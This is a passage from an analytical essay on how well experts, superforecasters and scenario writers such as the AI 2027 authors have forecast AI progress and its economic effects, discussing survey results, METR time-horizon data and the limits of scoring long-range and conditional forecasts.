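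The participants overestimated progress in at least one technology, the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by machines. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes to be captured in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules.

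The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range views deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but that error alone doesn't show that their long-range estimates of risk are too low.

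Another Forecasting Research Institute project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved one each, or three in total. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of a few problems is a poor measure of how far AI had advanced.

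The same pattern appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents predicted what METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, for a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast implied that the figure would double about every seven months, which was close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than the rate METR had measured since 2024.

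In that survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. Treated as a single person's forecast, these figures give an overall median in the late 2050s. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The errors on tests are a reason to move the median date earlier, but we can't use them to work out how much earlier, because an AI can pass an exam long before it can do every office job.

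### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AIs take over AI research and superintelligence arrives in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. Measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months, and the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

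The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published their figures. Their result depends on the averaging method. They first averaged within categories of prediction, while counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent on the February data.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd found his own forecasts from March 2025 too slow as well. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months generally took between six and 18 months. The panels therefore expected too little progress, and *AI 2027* too much. But the comparison covers only 18 months in one field,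 and the group that came closest might have done worst if progress had stalled.

Forecasters have kept moving their dates since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured progress was faster and partly because a new model had impressed him, and he cut the length of task he thought such an AI must be able to complete from three years to one. With the length of task AI can complete doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the three had added other methods because, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation,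 or whether any does.

After METR reported on Anthropic in November, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes METR's findings as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the slower pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo found, because they averaged many quantities, whereas METR studied the speed of one company's research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He finds that real work is messier than test tasks. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had predicted. Nobody has shown which of these measures best predicts a break.

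On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from roughly the 2050s in early 2022 to the early 2030s in 2023, and has stayed near there since. The site's definition requires, among other things, that the system be able to assemble a model car. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and learns nothing new should move her date one year later each year, so a fall of about twenty years in little more than a year is a very large revision. It could be a reasonable response to ChatGPT and its successors, or a sign that the earlier median was poorly supported.

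A forecaster who can predict which way she will revise next should already have revised. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi). He argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, while some were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Forecasts over decades

Most of these records cover less than five years. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from past attempts because the forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. There was also usually no simple forecasting rule to compare them with, so a good score might only mean that the questions had been easy.

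Precise questions solve part of this problem, but their answers can take years to arrive. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. Four years later, 69 had unambiguous answers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

In a 2023 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast on the subjects where specialists had shown no advantage even over short periods.

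Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even 25 years of results can therefore depend on whether one rare event happened. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to a break that doesn't happen will usually score worse than one who gives it 1 percent, but a single period without a break isn't enough to tell which forecast was more sensible.

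### What people expect if AI advances quickly

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the largest recent survey on what would follow advanced AI. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it.

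Participants first forecast how they expected the American economy to develop. They then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The next table shows the medians for annual growth in the five years to 2050, with the 10th and 90th percentiles for rapid progress.

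| Group | Growth expected overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Over 25 years, growth of 1 percent a year would raise output by 28 percent, while growth of 7 percent would raise it more than fivefold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected rapid AI progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force to 55 percent by 2050, with a range from 45.5 to 61 percent. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

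These ranges leave out much of the disagreement because each limit is the median of the limits that individual economists gave. For example, three economists with ranges of 0 to 2 percent, 1 to 7 percent and 6 to 20 percent would together produce a range of 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues also combined the full distributions, but they capped growth at 10 percent when they did so, and some AI experts had forecast much more.

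Published models vary even more. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year once AI can do nearly all human work. These estimates differ partly because they assume different kinds of AI. Everyone in the survey, however, considered the same scenarios, and experts still disagreed more about the economic effects of powerful AI than about how soon it would come. In terms of a mixture forecast, they disagreed more about what to expect if a break happens than about how likely one is.

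The economists expected modest growth even with very capable AI because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and because power stations and data centres take years to build. Several also noted that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth, but that describes the present regime, and Malthus could have said something similar about rising wages. The delays are stronger evidence because their causes might survive a break, though AI that could run building sites and reorganise companies would shorten some of them.

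In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about the effects on society if AI research accelerated. With so few people, one or two unusual answers can move a group's median noticeably.

The wording of a survey can also change what its numbers mean. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked members what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. A member who is certain that most will choose "moderate" may still expect 20 percent to choose "rapid", so her answer of 20 percent is not the probability she assigns to rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it presented these answers.

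Forecasts that are conditional on rapid AI progress can't be scored if progress turns out to be slow. Prediction markets have the same problem and have to refund bets when the condition fails. Even if AI does advance rapidly, high growth would not show that AI caused it. For example, avoiding a war over Taiwan, where most cutting-edge chips are made, would make rapid progress by 2030 much more likely and would also help growth.

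AI systems may not fill this gap soon. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse. Researchers are still working on a better way to measure newer systems. A test of conditional forecasts can include conditions that have come true before, such as a change of government or a rise in interest rates, but not the arrival of superintelligence, because nobody has an answer to score the forecasts against.
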